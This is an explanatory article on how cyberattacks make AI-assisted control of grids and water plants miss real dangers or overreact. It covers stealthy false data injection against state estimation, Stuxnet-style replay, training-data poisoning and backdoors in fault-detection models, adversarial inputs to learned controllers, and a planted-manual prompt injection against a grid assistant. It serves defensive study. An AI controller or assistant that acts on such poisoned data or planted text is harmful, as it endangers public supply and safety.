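# Complacent and overreactive failures of AI-assisted infrastructure control under cyberattack

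## What are complacent and overreactive failures in AI-assisted infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, gas, drinking water and transport. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control the physical equipment in these systems, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Fixed rules have automated parts of this work for decades, and operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot faults, advise control-room staff and, in some plants, control the equipment directly. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) describes power grids, factories and data centres moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee heads Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company.

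An attacker who tampers with the readings, training or instructions of an AI-assisted control system can cause two opposite kinds of failure. In a complacent failure, the system does too little or nothing about a real danger, as when a water plant keeps its chlorine dose too low because a falsified reading looks normal. In an overreactive failure, the system acts when no action is needed, or acts far more strongly than the actual situation requires, as when a plant raises the dose to correct a shortage that does not exist.

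The two labels are descriptions, not established terms. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a close equivalent, "errors of omission and commission", for systems that fail to act when they should or act inappropriately under pressure. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how fake sensor readings can make an industrial system adjust itself in damaging ways and how falsified data can hide an attack already under way, but it doesn't pair the two problems.

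### The control loop

A hypothetical power line can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). Current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag, so the limit is mostly there to keep the line from getting too hot. A modest overload therefore does its damage over minutes rather than immediately.

A sensor at the substation measures the flow. A communication link carries the reading to the control room, where a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects it along with readings from the rest of the network. The system also sends commands to remote equipment.

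Raw readings are incomplete and slightly wrong, so software computes the most likely condition of the whole network from the measurements that arrived and the positions of the breakers, which determine what connects to what. This is called state estimation, and every later step depends on it.

The next step is the decision, which a person usually makes in grid control rooms. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes engineers who work through the options by hand and check them in a simulator. They can change how lines connect, order one power station to produce less and another more (redispatch), limit consumption or draw on batteries. Software that turns the readings into actions or recommended actions is the controller, whether it is a fixed rule, a trained model or a language model.

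The command travels back over the link to an actuator, a device that carries it out physically, such as the motor that opens a breaker or the valve that feeds a turbine. New readings come in, and the loop repeats.

Protective relays work outside this loop. A relay measures current locally and opens a breaker when the current stays too high for too long, without a command from the control room. This protects the line but shifts its entire load at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload.

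Automatic disconnection therefore sets a deadline for any other remedy. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If the line would disconnect in 20 minutes and redispatch takes 12, the control room has 8 minutes to start it. Delays in the control loop reduce this margin. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an AI system that should adjust a battery within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive, so even a good decision comes too late.

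### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI usually enters the loop at the decision step, and what matters most there is how much it may do without a person.

At the lowest degree, the AI only advises. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of the state's grid, was piloting such an assistant in 2025. Its operators had been sifting through many outage reports by hand, often under time pressure, and many of the reports were in free text. According to Stewart and colleagues, the assistant extracts the important terms, matches them with SCADA, map and weather data, and answers in ordinary language. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon's cloud-computing arm to test decision support for wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. Some grid operators mean to stay at this degree. The chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs a large grid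 in the eastern United States, wrote in October that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

At the middle degree, the AI system prepares an action, and a person must approve it before the equipment moves. Published accounts of live power or water systems that work this way are scarce. Stewart and colleagues treat it as an intermediate stage for a grid tool. The tool would first run in parallel with human decisions without controlling anything, then make recommendations for people to approve. It would move on to automation only after meeting a clear standard, and their example is 99% correct recommendations. The nearest current work is in rail. Mussi and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of the German and Swiss railways, report that network operators are exploring assistants that propose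 new schedules after a disruption for human dispatchers to validate.

At the highest degree, the controller acts without approval, and there are many examples. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes one at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from the raw gas. They are learned controllers, trained in a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the supplier, Yokogawa, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

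Water utilities in South Korea have gone further than most in giving AI control of water treatment. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* describes a plant where, from May 2025, AI doses the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. A delegation from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) visited the Hwaseong plant, where AI runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* dates the Hwaseong pilot to 2022 and describes a plan to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024.

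There are fewer examples in electricity. Stewart and colleagues say the industry is cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, but they point to Entergy Louisiana, whose system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures and reroute power. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

Sharma and Pursiainen make finer distinctions, separating full automation from automation under a supervisor who can interrupt, and adding a strategic mode in which people set the goals and limits. Their main boundary is the same as the one used here, between systems in which a person can intervene and systems that need a person's approval before acting. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute and more than 25 founding members are drawing up a common framework of autonomy levels and failure modes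 for the electricity industry.

The degree of human involvement affects overreactive failures more than complacent ones. An approval step lets a person refuse an unnecessary action, but it gives them nothing to review when a misled controller proposes no action.

### Defining the two failures

Both failures are mismatches between the action the controller took and the action the system's true state required. The definition does not depend on what the controller could see, so a controller that correctly applies a sensible rule to a false reading has still failed.

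The power line makes this exact. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every megawatt of generation moved elsewhere takes one megawatt off the line. Then

required relief = max(0, true flow − 100 MW)

while the controller, which has only the reported flow to go on, orders

relief ordered = max(0, reported flow − 100 MW).

With honest readings the two are equal. With false ones they come apart.

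| True flow | Reported flow | Relief required | Relief ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 MW | 108 MW | 8 MW | 8 MW | Correct action |
| 85 MW | 85 MW | 0 | 0 | Correctly no action |
| 108 MW | 85 MW | 8 MW | 0 | Complacent failure |
| 85 MW | 108 MW | 0 | 8 MW | Overreactive failure |
| 108 MW | 102 MW | 8 MW | 2 MW | Complacent failure: too little |
| 108 MW | 140 MW | 8 MW | 40 MW | Overreactive failure: far too much |

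In the third row, the line keeps heating up until a relay disconnects it. In the fourth, power stations change their output unnecessarily. The last two rows matter because a controller can respond to a real problem and still be complacent or overreactive.

A drastic action is an overreaction only when actual conditions don't require it. Californian utilities cut power to whole districts in dry, windy weather because a damaged live line can start a wildfire. Stewart and colleagues cite these shutoffs as cases where an outage is the lesser harm. The same shutoff on a calm day, triggered by falsified weather data, would be an overreactive failure, though the two might look identical from the control room. A mistake can also be both complacent and overreactive, as when a controller needlessly relieves one line and neglects the line that needed relief.

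When there is no attacker, engineers call this pair of errors missed alarms and false alarms. A smoke detector misses an alarm when it stays silent during a fire, and gives a false alarm when it goes off over burnt toast. Complacent and overreactive failures are versions of these errors that arise under attack and extend from the alarm to the controller's action. As with ordinary alarms, guarding against one error can make the other more likely. If the operator of the power line is worried about falsified low readings, they might set the controller to step in at 80 MW instead of 100. The controller would then give some relief to a line that carries 108 MW but shows 85, but it would also do so for a line that really carries 85 MW and doesn't need it, even on days without an attack.

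### Where an attacker can tamper

There are four points at which an attacker can mislead a controller:

- Live measurements: the attacker alters readings on their way to the controller, a method known as false data injection, so that it works from a false picture.
- Training data: doctored examples teach a learned controller the wrong response before it goes into service.
- Instructions and text: a language-model operator, meaning a large language model that reads plant or grid data and recommends or issues control actions through software tools, may treat a planted passage in a manual or a message as genuine guidance.
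- The model or its settings: someone who can change the controller's parameters, limits or updates changes how it responds to perfectly honest readings.

Tampering at a single point can produce either failure. Stewart and colleagues assessed what each type of attack could do to different uses of AI in the grid. For a system that schedules maintenance, false temperature or vibration readings lead to "premature or missed maintenance", an overreactive and a complacent failure respectively. Tampering with the same system's weights could make it less responsive to warning signs such as temperature spikes. They gave their highest consequence rating to autonomous grid control, where false frequency data could split the network unnecessarily. These are expert judgements about what could happen, not a record of incidents, and the researchers warn that severity depends heavily on how a utility has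 installed the system.

In water treatment, a sensor reading can lead to a physical action in only a few steps. Shin (2025) describes an AI-run plant that uses measurements of residual chlorine and temperature to predict how long the water stays in the basin and how much chlorine evaporates, then sets the chlorine dose from those predictions. A false measurement therefore affects how much chlorine goes into the water.

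Attackers can also act less directly, through the text an AI assistant reads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator whose assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, or a model update, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. Every sensor reading could be accurate in this scenario, so checking the measurements would not reveal the problem.

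### Robustness, resilience and ordinary malfunction

People often use the terms robustness and resilience interchangeably, but they describe different properties. Robustness is how little a system's performance drops when something disturbs or attacks it. Resilience is how well the system keeps its essential function during an attack and how fast it recovers. Sharma and Pursiainen describe resilience as the capacity to absorb shocks, recover and adapt. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) discuss both terms as they apply to AI agents that relieve overloaded power lines.

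A system can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. A controller that ignores false readings up to a certain size, but leaves staff no way to run the network by hand once a larger one gets through, is robust but not very resilient. A simpler controller might act on the first false reading, but if the control room staff notice within minutes, switch it off and bring the line back under 100 MW themselves, the system as a whole is resilient even though the controller is not robust. A test that measures only the controller's performance under attack would rank the first system above the second, which is the wrong order for anyone whose main concern is maintaining the power supply.

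Both mistakes can occur without malice. If a corroded sensor reports 85 MW on a line that carries 108, the line will heat up just as it would if an attacker had falsified the reading. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish weaknesses that come from outside, including hostile interference, from those that arise within the system, such as sensor failure, worn hardware and software defects, and they allow for mixtures of the two. An attack changes how likely sensors are to be wrong together. If two sensors measure the same line and each independently gives a wrong reading one time in a thousand, both will be wrong together about one time in a million. An attacker who controls the link they share can make both report the same wrong value at once, and can choose to do so on the hottest afternoon of the year. Reliability in ordinary service therefore reveals little about behaviour under attack.

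It is also difficult to tell the two apart afterwards. Lee reports that too many industrial organisations cannot establish whether an incident was a cyberattack, a malfunction or an operator's error, because they never collected the necessary data from their operational networks. Lee expects AI to make this worse by adding layers of automated decisions. Some incidents are real attacks. In December 2025 a group known as Electrum, which Lee holds responsible for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid, struck Poland's distributed energy resources (a category that includes wind and solar farms) and the systems that manage them.

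## How can an attack make a controller miss a real danger?

Meters drift, stick and fail in ordinary service, so grid software checks their readings against one another before anyone relies on them. This check works well against a single faulty meter but can fail completely when an attacker changes several readings together.

### Why false readings can look consistent

State estimation begins with a model of how the meter readings depend on the condition of the network. In the linear version, which engineers use as an approximation,

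z = Hx + e

The list z holds the readings, x holds the quantities that describe the network's true state, and e holds the meters' errors. The matrix H converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give, and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. A network normally has more readings than unknown quantities, which makes it possible to check the readings against one another.

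The software chooses the state whose predicted readings lie closest to the actual ones, with more weight on the more accurate meters. This is a weighted least-squares estimate:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights. Bad-data detection then takes the residual, which is the difference between the actual readings and the ones the estimate predicts, and raises an alarm if its overall size exceeds a threshold τ:

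‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Engineers set τ from the meters' known accuracy and the false-alarm rate they will accept. After an alarm, the software can remove the reading that fits worst, estimate again and repeat until the remaining readings pass the test. The control-centre simulator in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021) works this way.

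Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed where the test is blind. Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is some change in the network's state. These are exactly the changes the meters would have shown if the state really had moved by c. Then

new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

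The estimate is now wrong by c and the residual is the same as before. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the altered ones will too. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it only makes ordinary meter noise set off more alarms.

An example with three meters shows how this can happen. Suppose the line from the earlier example, with its 100 MW limit, is one of two lines leaving a substation. One meter measures the power coming in, and each outgoing line has its own meter. Ignoring losses, power in must equal power out. If the meters are typically wrong by about 1 MW and the operator accepts a false alarm in one check out of twenty, the threshold is about 2.

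| Readings | Power in (MW) | Overloaded line (MW) | Other line (MW) | Estimate for overloaded line (MW) | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 149 | 108 | 40 | 108.3 | 0.6 |
| One false | 149 | 85 | 40 | 93.0 | 13.9 |
| Two false | 126 | 85 | 40 | 85.3 | 0.6 |

Changing only the line's own meter sets off the alarm, but with only three meters, all the readings fit equally badly and the software can't tell which one is wrong. If the attacker also lowers the incoming reading by 23 MW, the readings are physically consistent and the alarm doesn't go off. The controller then orders no relief for the line, which is actually carrying 108 MW.

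Real grids do not follow the linear model exactly. Liu and colleagues concede that it loses accuracy on large networks, and a review, *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), counts the nonlinearity of the true equations as an advantage for the defender. The advantage is limited because, as Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, even under the full equations the residual measures only how far the readings are from the nearest set of readings that physics allows. False readings that stay close enough to that set can go undetected, however the attacker produced them. Their simulations covered test networks of 14 to 200 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

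### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know which readings must change together and be able to change them. In the three-meter example, an attacker who can't reach the incoming meter would be exposed by the mismatch. In simulations on a 300-bus test network, Liu and colleagues found that shifting one chosen quantity usually required altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters. But the right ten depend on the network's current layout, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages. Many of the meters are also inside protected substations, and experienced staff may notice that something is wrong.

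Later research has reduced the knowledge an attacker needs more than the access they need. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* describes "blind" attacks that require little or no information about the network's layout. Xiao and Weng got false readings past the test by using historical measurements and the general form of the equations instead of a detailed grid model. But many attacks that learn from data assume the attacker can alter every sensor, as *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) points out, and meters the attacker can't alter can still reveal an inconsistency.

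An attack that fools the estimator can still fail to damage the grid. Operators of large grids follow the N-1 rule, which means they keep enough spare capacity that the loss of any single component overloads nothing else. Their software simulates those losses one by one. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested how this rule affects attacks on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. Attacks planned with a simplified model of the control room caused no overloads. Even with complete knowledge of the control room's software and settings, the attacker couldn't overload a line in normal operation.

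The attack could still hide the loss of the safety margin. In one case, the operator's software showed no violation after any single failure, but the failure of one particular line would have loaded another to 112.2% of its limit. This complacent failure stays dormant until that line fails, so the attacker must either cause the second failure or wait for it. The attacks worked against 8 of the 25 lines and transformers the researchers targeted, most of the overloads were under 10%, and one example required control of the measurements at more than 800 buses. The attack needs far more than ten meters because pushing a line past its limit requires faking a shift in demand across a whole region, while a few meters can be enough to corrupt one estimated quantity.

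This result is not a reliable guide to systems other than large transmission grids. The protection comes from the spare capacity that the N-1 rule requires operators to keep, and from the large number of readings an attacker must keep consistent with one another. A treatment plant that sets its chlorine dose from a handful of sensors has much less of both.

### Replaying normal readings

An attacker can record genuine readings and later play them back to the controller in place of live ones. The recorded readings agree with one another because they were once true. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), this takes no detailed knowledge of the system's parameters or control logic. A recording can't respond to anything new, so engineers can add small random variations to the control signals and check that the readings follow. This makes detection more likely but worsens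 control performance.

The historical case is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner reconstructs an early version, a sample of which surfaced in 2007. This version targeted the plant's protection system, which closes valves around a failing centrifuge so that the rest can keep running. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control-room screens showed normal operation and any software alarms did not go off. The plant's control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer reached the equipment.

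Meanwhile the malware closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges and could not leave. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* puts the number at 330 valves on 110 centrifuges. Relief valves with their own controllers should have released the pressure, but Langner thinks the malware falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers read any pressure as normal.

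The better-known later version changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. According to Langner, it suspended the legitimate program during the attack and did not use the replay that many accounts attribute to it. Any display that took its figures from the controller's memory would therefore have shown the last normal speed, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly varies in ordinary operation. Staff in the hall could probably have heard the machines slowing almost to a standstill if they had taken off their ear protection. How much damage either version did is still unclear.

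Stuxnet used no AI, and the controllers it deceived followed fixed rules. A learned controller fed the same 21-second loop of recorded sensor readings would have had no better information.

### Teaching a model that danger is normal

Replay and false data injection both require the attacker to be tampering with readings when the danger arises. Data poisoning instead tampers with the model's training, so that the model later misjudges accurate readings. In the 100 MW example, every meter would correctly show an overload and the residual test would pass because the readings were accurate, but the controller would have learned not to respond to that pattern.

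In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on attacks against grid models and found far more work on altered inputs at run time than on poisoned training data. They attribute the gap to an assumption that training is secure. That assumption is questionable for grids, because their models need frequent updates as renewable output and weather patterns change. In the poisoning studies they review, researchers have poisoned models that forecast demand, detect electricity theft and even detect bad data. Fewer of these studies propose defences than studies of run-time attacks do.

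A demand forecast that is too low is a delayed complacent failure, because the operator schedules too little generation and may have to cut customers off when the demand arrives. Agah and colleagues describe run-time tampering with the same result, in which a one-degree error in weather data can cause a large error in the demand forecast.

Backdoors are the form of data poisoning that is hardest to catch in testing. The attacker supplies training examples that pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with the wrong answer. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests expose the backdoor only if they happen to include the trigger. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in models that detect and locate electrical faults, and report success with 10% of the training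 data poisoned. Corrupting that much data would be hard inside a utility that guards its own records, but easier if the data or the model comes from a supplier. *Mind the Intention* (2026) extends the idea to forecasting models used to operate local distribution networks, and describes backdoors as largely unexplored in power system operation. The evidence so far comes from experiments, which show that such models can learn to fail when a trigger appears, but not how often an attacker could plant a backdoor in practice.

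### Stopping an emergency controller from acting

A learned controller can also fail when its training was sound and its inputs are only slightly wrong. Delay does the most harm in emergency control. After a fault, voltage may drop and stay low. The last resort is load shedding, which means quickly disconnecting some customers so that the supply to everyone else recovers. The standard in the test described next required voltage to return to 95% of normal within four seconds, so a controller failed if it shed too little load or shed the right amount too late.

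Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, ran what they believed was the first thorough study of attacks on such controllers. In their simulated 39-bus grid, the controller received the voltage at four buses and the remaining load at three, and at each step it chose how much load to disconnect at those three. The attacker made small changes to these inputs to bring the controller's decision as close as possible to "no load shedding".

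Without an attack, voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. Under five versions of the targeted attack, it was below the curve between 27% and 39% of the time. The controller's score, a running penalty in which closer to zero is better, fell from about −2,300 to between −17,200 and −27,200.

General-purpose attacks, which changed the inputs by the same average amount but weren't designed to cause a particular action, also worsened the score, to between −5,700 and −9,500. Yet the time below the curve barely changed, from 0.7% to 0.9%. The score also penalises disconnected load and pointless commands, so these attacks probably made the controller wasteful but not dangerous. The grid failed to recover only when the attack was explicitly designed to make the controller do nothing.

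These attackers knew the controller's internal parameters, an assumption that favours the attacker. Wan and colleagues therefore tested disturbances designed against one controller on two others whose parameters the attacker did not have. Time below the curve still rose, by an average of about 27 percentage points on one and 15 on the other. They also tried a defence that replaces the newest observation with whichever recent one differs from it most, because they expected an attacker to concentrate on the newest. The defence held time below the curve to 16% or less under every targeted attack, though 16% is still more than twenty times the normal figure. When there was no attack, it worsened the score by about 5%.

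An earlier experiment suggests that some of the fragility comes from learning itself. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave several voltage controllers inputs altered by no more than 5%. The attacker could query the controllers but did not know how they worked internally. On a 39-bus network, the average scores of two learned controllers fell from −2.9 to −15.4 and from −1.4 to −8.2. The score of a conventional controller, which calculates its actions from an explicit model of the grid, fell only from −1.4 to −2.4.

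Both studies are old by the standards of machine learning and used small simulated grids, and Wan and colleagues left a fuller treatment of the grid's physical constraints to later work. The studies' percentages are therefore no guide to what would happen on a real network today. The mechanism is harder to dismiss. A small change in a controller's inputs can keep it from responding correctly to an emergency, even when it has learned the right response.

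### Why nobody notices

A missed danger is harder to notice at first than an unnecessary shutdown, which leaves a time-stamped command and usually draws complaints. When a controller misses a danger, the log shows only that it did nothing, as it does for most of a normal day. A gate that checks each proposed action against independent meters cannot catch this failure unless it also runs when the controller proposes no action.

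Staff who become suspicious will check the readings, but the attacker has changed them. The plant's database stores the false values as history, so an investigation that starts from the database starts from false data. If the attacker has poisoned the model instead, the readings are accurate and the fault lies in training examples that nobody may have looked at for months.

An attacker can also weaken detection in advance by causing false alarms. CSET describes research in which small disturbances to the data produced a stream of them without altering the industrial process. Staff who face enough false alarms are likely to make the detector less sensitive or stop paying attention to it. These overreactions can therefore lead to a complacent failure, in which a real attack gets through.

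Often, people finally notice the problem because of a physical effect, such as a hot line, an odd noise, or a breaker that opens for no reason visible on the screen.

### Does physical protection make this harmless?

Protection equipment addresses much of the problem described above. Relays work outside the control loop, so one would still disconnect the overloaded line in the three-meter example even if the controller missed the overload. A mechanical pressure-relief valve has no network connection, and CSET notes that cyberattacks cannot reach such devices, which limit the destruction an attacker can cause.

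But a relay protects the equipment rather than the supply to customers, so the missed 8 MW overload can lead to the sudden loss of a 108 MW path. Emergency load shedding is one of the last defences against a wider blackout. If a misled controller withholds it, the remaining devices mostly work by disconnecting more equipment.

Many harms never trip a protective device such as a breaker. Examples include too little chlorine in drinking water and false readings that slightly raise a utility's pumping bill for a year. Langner believes Stuxnet's designers deliberately kept its damage below the level that would trip such a device. The early version monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before a catastrophe, apparently so that the rotors would wear out early and the plant's engineers would blame unreliable machines.

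Attackers also target protection systems that run on software, as they did at Natanz. CSET describes two later attempts. The malware that caused the 2016 blackout in Ukraine was also meant to disrupt the grid's protection features, but it failed to do so. In 2017, attackers tried to gain access to the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but a mistake in their code made the safety system shut the plant down. Without that mistake, they would have got in and could have caused physical damage.

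## How can an attack make a controller overreact?

In an overreactive failure, an attacker uses false information to make the defender's own controller take a damaging action, such as opening a breaker or closing a valve. Engineers design many emergency actions to be fast and hard to block, because a delay in a real emergency can do more harm than an unnecessary action. That speed also leaves little time to catch a false alarm.

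### False signs of danger

A steam turbine can spin dangerously fast if its generator suddenly delivers less electricity while steam keeps flowing in. At a power plant in Florida, the turbine's controls guarded against this by comparing steam input with electrical output and closing valves when the two differed by more than 20%. On 11 January 2019, a bad connection interrupted one voltage measurement, which made the calculated output fall well below the real one, according to *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. The controls then closed the valves even though nothing was wrong with the turbine.

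Closing the valves cut the output, which made the mismatch disappear, so the controls reopened them. The output recovered, the mismatch returned and the valves closed again. This cycle repeated about every four seconds and swung the plant's output by about 200 MW. Its frequency happened to match one at which the whole eastern grid naturally oscillates, and swings of about 50 MW reached New England. After 18 minutes, plant staff still couldn't explain the valve movements and shut the turbine down by hand.

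Nobody attacked this plant, but falsifying that one voltage would have started the same cycle. The plant's redundancy would not have helped, because its control system required two of three power signals to agree, and all three took their voltage from the same transformer. The protective relays used a different transformer and registered no fault.

Other emergency actions have the same weakness. A false low-voltage reading can make a load-shedding controller disconnect customers, and a false high-pressure reading can shut down a plant. Load shedding mostly follows fixed rules today, but researchers have proposed learned controllers for it, as in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A false reading may not have to look alarming to trigger a learned controller.

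### Pushing a learned controller across a boundary

A fixed rule changes its action at a threshold that someone chose, such as 100 MW. A learned controller also has boundaries between actions, but they depend on all its inputs and come from training, so nobody knows exactly where they are. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the inputs, calculated to push the controller across one of these boundaries.

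Suppose a battery controller scales 30 inputs to run from 0 to 1, adds those that favour charging and subtracts the rest. It charges if the total is above zero and discharges if it is below. If noise moves every input up or down by 0.03 at random, the changes largely cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.16. An attacker who knows which way each input counts can move each one by 0.03 towards charging, which raises the total by 30 × 0.03 = 0.9. A total of −0.5 then becomes 0.4, and the controller charges instead of discharging, although no single reading looks odd. Neural networks behave roughly like this sum when the changes are small.

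*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tests this on controllers that charge and discharge a building's battery. The tests ran in CityLearn, a simulation built on recorded data from Californian homes. The controller received 31 inputs, including weather, solar output, prices and the battery's charge, and the attacker altered these inputs but not the battery itself. The paper reports electricity consumption relative to the same building without a learned controller, so 1.00 means the controller saves nothing.

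With unaltered inputs, one controller brought consumption down to 0.88. The simplest attacks changed about 99% of its decisions but raised consumption to only 0.91–0.93, because most of the new decisions were close to the old ones, such as charging slightly faster. An attack that steered the controller towards the worst available action each time raised consumption to 3.27, but it was easy to spot because it shifted the temperature readings by several degrees at every step.

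The researchers designed their own attack to fall between these extremes, aiming only to swap charging and discharging. Its effect depended heavily on how the controller chose its actions. A controller that could pick any charging rate reversed 96% of its decisions, and consumption rose to 1.24. One limited to 20 fixed levels reversed 26%, and consumption reached only 0.96. When the researchers limited the changes so that the altered readings passed a statistical comparison with the genuine ones, consumption rose by nearly 10% for the first type and about 3% for the second. Even then, comparing each reading with the previous one revealed the tampering, given a long enough record.

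Those results assume white-box access, in which the attacker can read the controller's internal parameters. In the black-box version, the attacker could see only the controller's inputs and decisions, so it trained an imitation of the controller and designed the changes against that. This worked but took larger changes. Cancelling the 20-level controller's savings took changes about four times the size at which statistical tests could detect them. Changes less than half as large cancelled the savings of the controllers that could choose any rate. CityLearn does not model the wider grid, so the study can't show whether manipulating many buildings would overload it.

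*Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier attack on this kind of controller. Demand response means shifting electricity use to times when power is cheap or plentiful. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) examines demand response in factories where conventional software plans production around a neural network's price forecast. Kortmann and Cramer altered the forecast's inputs so that expensive hours looked cheap. The attacks reduced the savings, but when the changes were hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their financial advantage over running at a constant rate. The losses depended more on the direction in which the forecast changed than on the size of the change.

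Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, found the same on a simulated 123-bus distribution network. Their learned controller adjusted transformers, capacitors, batteries and solar inverters. Over 1,200 simulated hours, it let voltages leave the permitted range 650 times with unaltered readings and 5,437 times under a carefully aimed attack. A cruder attack that made larger changes to the readings caused only 3,000 violations. After the researchers trained the controller on perturbed readings, the violations fell to zero, and it also scored slightly better without an attack. However, they tested it only against the kinds and sizes of attack used in training. In CityLearn, Broda-Milian and colleagues found that training against an attacker reduced the damage but worsened ordinary performance, and they did not recommend it for a home battery.

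The evidence is mixed on whether learned controllers are generally more fragile than conventional ones. Chen and colleagues' conventional voltage controller lost much less performance than their learned ones. But Shereen, Kazari and Dán found the reverse in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, which tested controllers on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. False readings harmed the learned controllers less than the model-based ones, and effective attacks on the learned controllers were harder to compute. Both experiments were small, and the answer probably depends on the particular design. Tjhay and colleagues ran related tests on agents that relieve overloaded lines, including a test in which a simulated attacker learned when to strike.

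### Corrections that overshoot

A controller can also act in the right direction and still do harm, if it acts too strongly or too late. A proportional controller makes corrections in proportion to the reported error, and the multiplier is called its gain. If the error is a mismatch between electricity supply and demand, then

new mismatch = old mismatch − gain × reported mismatch

When readings are accurate and prompt, each step multiplies the mismatch by (1 − gain). With a gain between 0 and 1, the mismatch shrinks steadily. With a gain between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots but eventually settles, and above 2, each correction leaves a larger mismatch than the one before. The table shows how a controller with a gain of 1.1 responds after the grid suddenly falls 100 MW short.

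| Step | Accurate readings (MW) | Readings doubled (MW) | Readings one step late (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | +10 | +120 | −100 |
| 2 | −1 | −144 | +10 |
| 3 | 0 | +173 | +120 |
| 4 | 0 | −207 | +109 |
| 5 | 0 | +249 | −23 |
| 6 | 0 | −299 | −143 |

Doubling the readings has the same effect as raising the gain to 2.2, even though the controller's settings haven't changed. In the last column, every reading is genuine but old, so the controller keeps correcting a shortage that it has already fixed. Real power stations can change their output only within limits, so eventually the swings would stop growing or protection equipment would disconnect something.

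On large grids, automatic generation control (AGC) does this balancing. Operators divide the grid into areas, and each area's AGC calculates an area control error:

area control error = (actual exports − planned exports) + β × (actual frequency − normal frequency)

The factor β converts a frequency difference into megawatts. A positive error means the area is producing too much, so AGC lowers the output of its power stations until the error is zero. AGC needs only a few measurements, which makes it efficient but leaves little to check them against.

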